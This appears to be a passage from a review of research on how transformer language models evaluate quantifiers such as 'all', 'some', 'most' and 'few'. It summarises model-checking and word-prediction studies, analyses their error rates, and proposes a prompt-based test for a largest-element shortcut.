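Quantifiers can be tested without numbers. In *model-checking*, a solver gets a complete description of a situation and a sentence, and decides whether the sentence is true in that situation. Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2023), in *Identifying the limits of transformers when performing model-checking with natural language*, gave transformers this task in English. A short text describes a few named people, for example who is an actor and who is happy. It is followed by a sentence such as "all actors who are happy are scholars".

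The researchers built the data so that a model could not do well by using the quantifier alone. In a random situation, "all" sentences are usually false and "some" sentences usually true, so the researchers chose the answer first and then generated random situations until one matched it. They also removed situations in which nobody had one of the properties, since "every musician who is an actor is happy" is trivially true if no musicians are actors.

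Researchers fine-tuned models from the BERT, RoBERTa and T5 families on 500,000 examples for each type of sentence and tested them on another 100,000. The situations had at most four people. The type of sentence had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers suggest that transformers can partly understand the logic of such sentences but can't completely learn the rules for checking them.

*Not all quantifiers are equal* (Madusanka, Zahid and colleagues, 2023), a second study from the group, compared nine quantifiers directly. Each situation involved 8 to 14 people, and each quantifier had 8,000 training and 4,000 test examples, again with balanced answers. After fine-tuning, accuracy was 91.4 per cent for "all" and 92.2 per cent for "some". "Most" and "few" were the hardest.

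The study also gives *precision*, the share of True answers that are correct, and *recall*, the share of true sentences that the model recognises. Because the answers are balanced, these figures are enough to derive two separate error rates:

| Quantifier | Precision | Recall | False sentences judged true | True sentences judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88.6% | 95.3% | 12% | 5% |
| Some | 96.8% | 88.0% | 3% | 12% |

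So most errors on "all" are missed counterexamples, and most errors on "some" are missed witnesses. This pattern would be expected if the model searches for a person who settles the question and sometimes misses them.

Madusanka and colleagues instead think that fine-tuning overcorrects for expectations about the real world, where "all" sentences are usually false and "some" sentences usually true. Breaking down the errors by the number of counterexamples or witnesses would help decide between the explanations. If the model overlooks people, it should make far fewer errors when there are several counterexamples or witnesses.

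The researchers also tested models without fine-tuning, including ChatGPT and a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The original situations were too difficult to give meaningful results, so the researchers reduced them to between three and six people. None of these tests can reveal a largest-element shortcut, because the elements are people with names and properties, and nobody is described as larger than anyone else.

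### Earlier tests of "few", "most" and other quantifiers

Other studies from 2023 found poor results on quantifiers, but they measured something different. In *Rarely a problem?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) examined which word a model expects after phrases such as "most squirrels gather" and "few squirrels gather". After "most", they counted "nuts" as right and "nails" as wrong. After "few", they counted "nails" as right, since few squirrels gather nails. They tested 22 models on 960 sentences from two studies of human brain responses.

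The models usually preferred "nuts" in both cases. In the main experiment, no model got both the "most" and the "few" version of a sentence right more than 5 per cent of the time. Within a model family, larger models tended to do worse on "few". Michaelov and Bergen suggest that as models get larger, they become more sensitive to what is typical but not to the quantifier.

Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, disputes the finding that larger models understand "few" less well and attributes it to an unsuitable test method. Even if the finding holds, such errors aren't evidence of a largest-element shortcut, because the model isn't given a list to check and the supposedly correct answer depends on knowledge about squirrels. A strong association between "squirrels" and "nuts" may override the word "few", much as 70 overrides a counterexample, but the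 strength of that association doesn't depend on numerical size.

Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld (2023), in *GQG*, used 18,360 prompts that give explicit numbers, cover 15 quantifiers and follow a fixed pattern. In a typical prompt, there are 50 circles, 7 large and 43 small, and the model has to judge whether at least 4 of them are small. To judge "all", a model only has to compare a stated count with 50, without examining any items.

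The tests covered five Pythia models, a family of openly available language models built for research, with between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Accuracy ranged from 46 to 52 per cent, below the 53 per cent that always answering "false" would have scored. The largest model seems to have answered "true" out of habit instead of applying a rule. Its precision and recall are consistent with its accuracy only if the published table has their columns swapped, in which case it answered "true" to about 96 per cent of the prompts.

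Such a habit can look like poor understanding of quantifiers when the model may not have understood the instructions. The habit also isn't evidence of the largest-element shortcut. The largest number in the situation is 50 in every prompt, so the experiment can't show whether changing it would change the answer.

### Whether frontier models use the shortcut

None of these studies tests a current frontier model for the largest-element shortcut. The largest models in the two Toulouse papers are 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA that Meta released in 2024. The most relevant result, from the fine-tuned 8B model, counts against assuming that the shortcut carries over to models that read numbers as text. But it comes from heatmaps based on a few lists per cell and doesn't isolate a single outlier.

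A direct test would be cheap, since it needs only prompts. It could ask for one verdict on "every number is positive" for these lists:

| List | Correct answer | What the last number adds |
|---|---|---|
| 3, −2, 5, 1, 7 | False | An ordinary number |
| 3, −2, 5, 1, 70000000 | False | A large number with eight digits |
| 3, −2, 5, 1, 0.0000007 | False | A tiny number with eight digits |

The third list controls for numeral length, since a large number usually takes up more tokens than a small one and might draw attention for that reason alone. If a model answered True only to the second list, the number's size would be the likely cause. If it also answered True to the third, the numeral's length would be a better explanation.

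The test would also need entirely positive lists, longer lists, outliers in other positions and, for "some", large negative outliers. Researchers should run the prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning and code, because a model that checks the signs with a short program could answer correctly for every list even if its attention alone would be dominated by the largest number.
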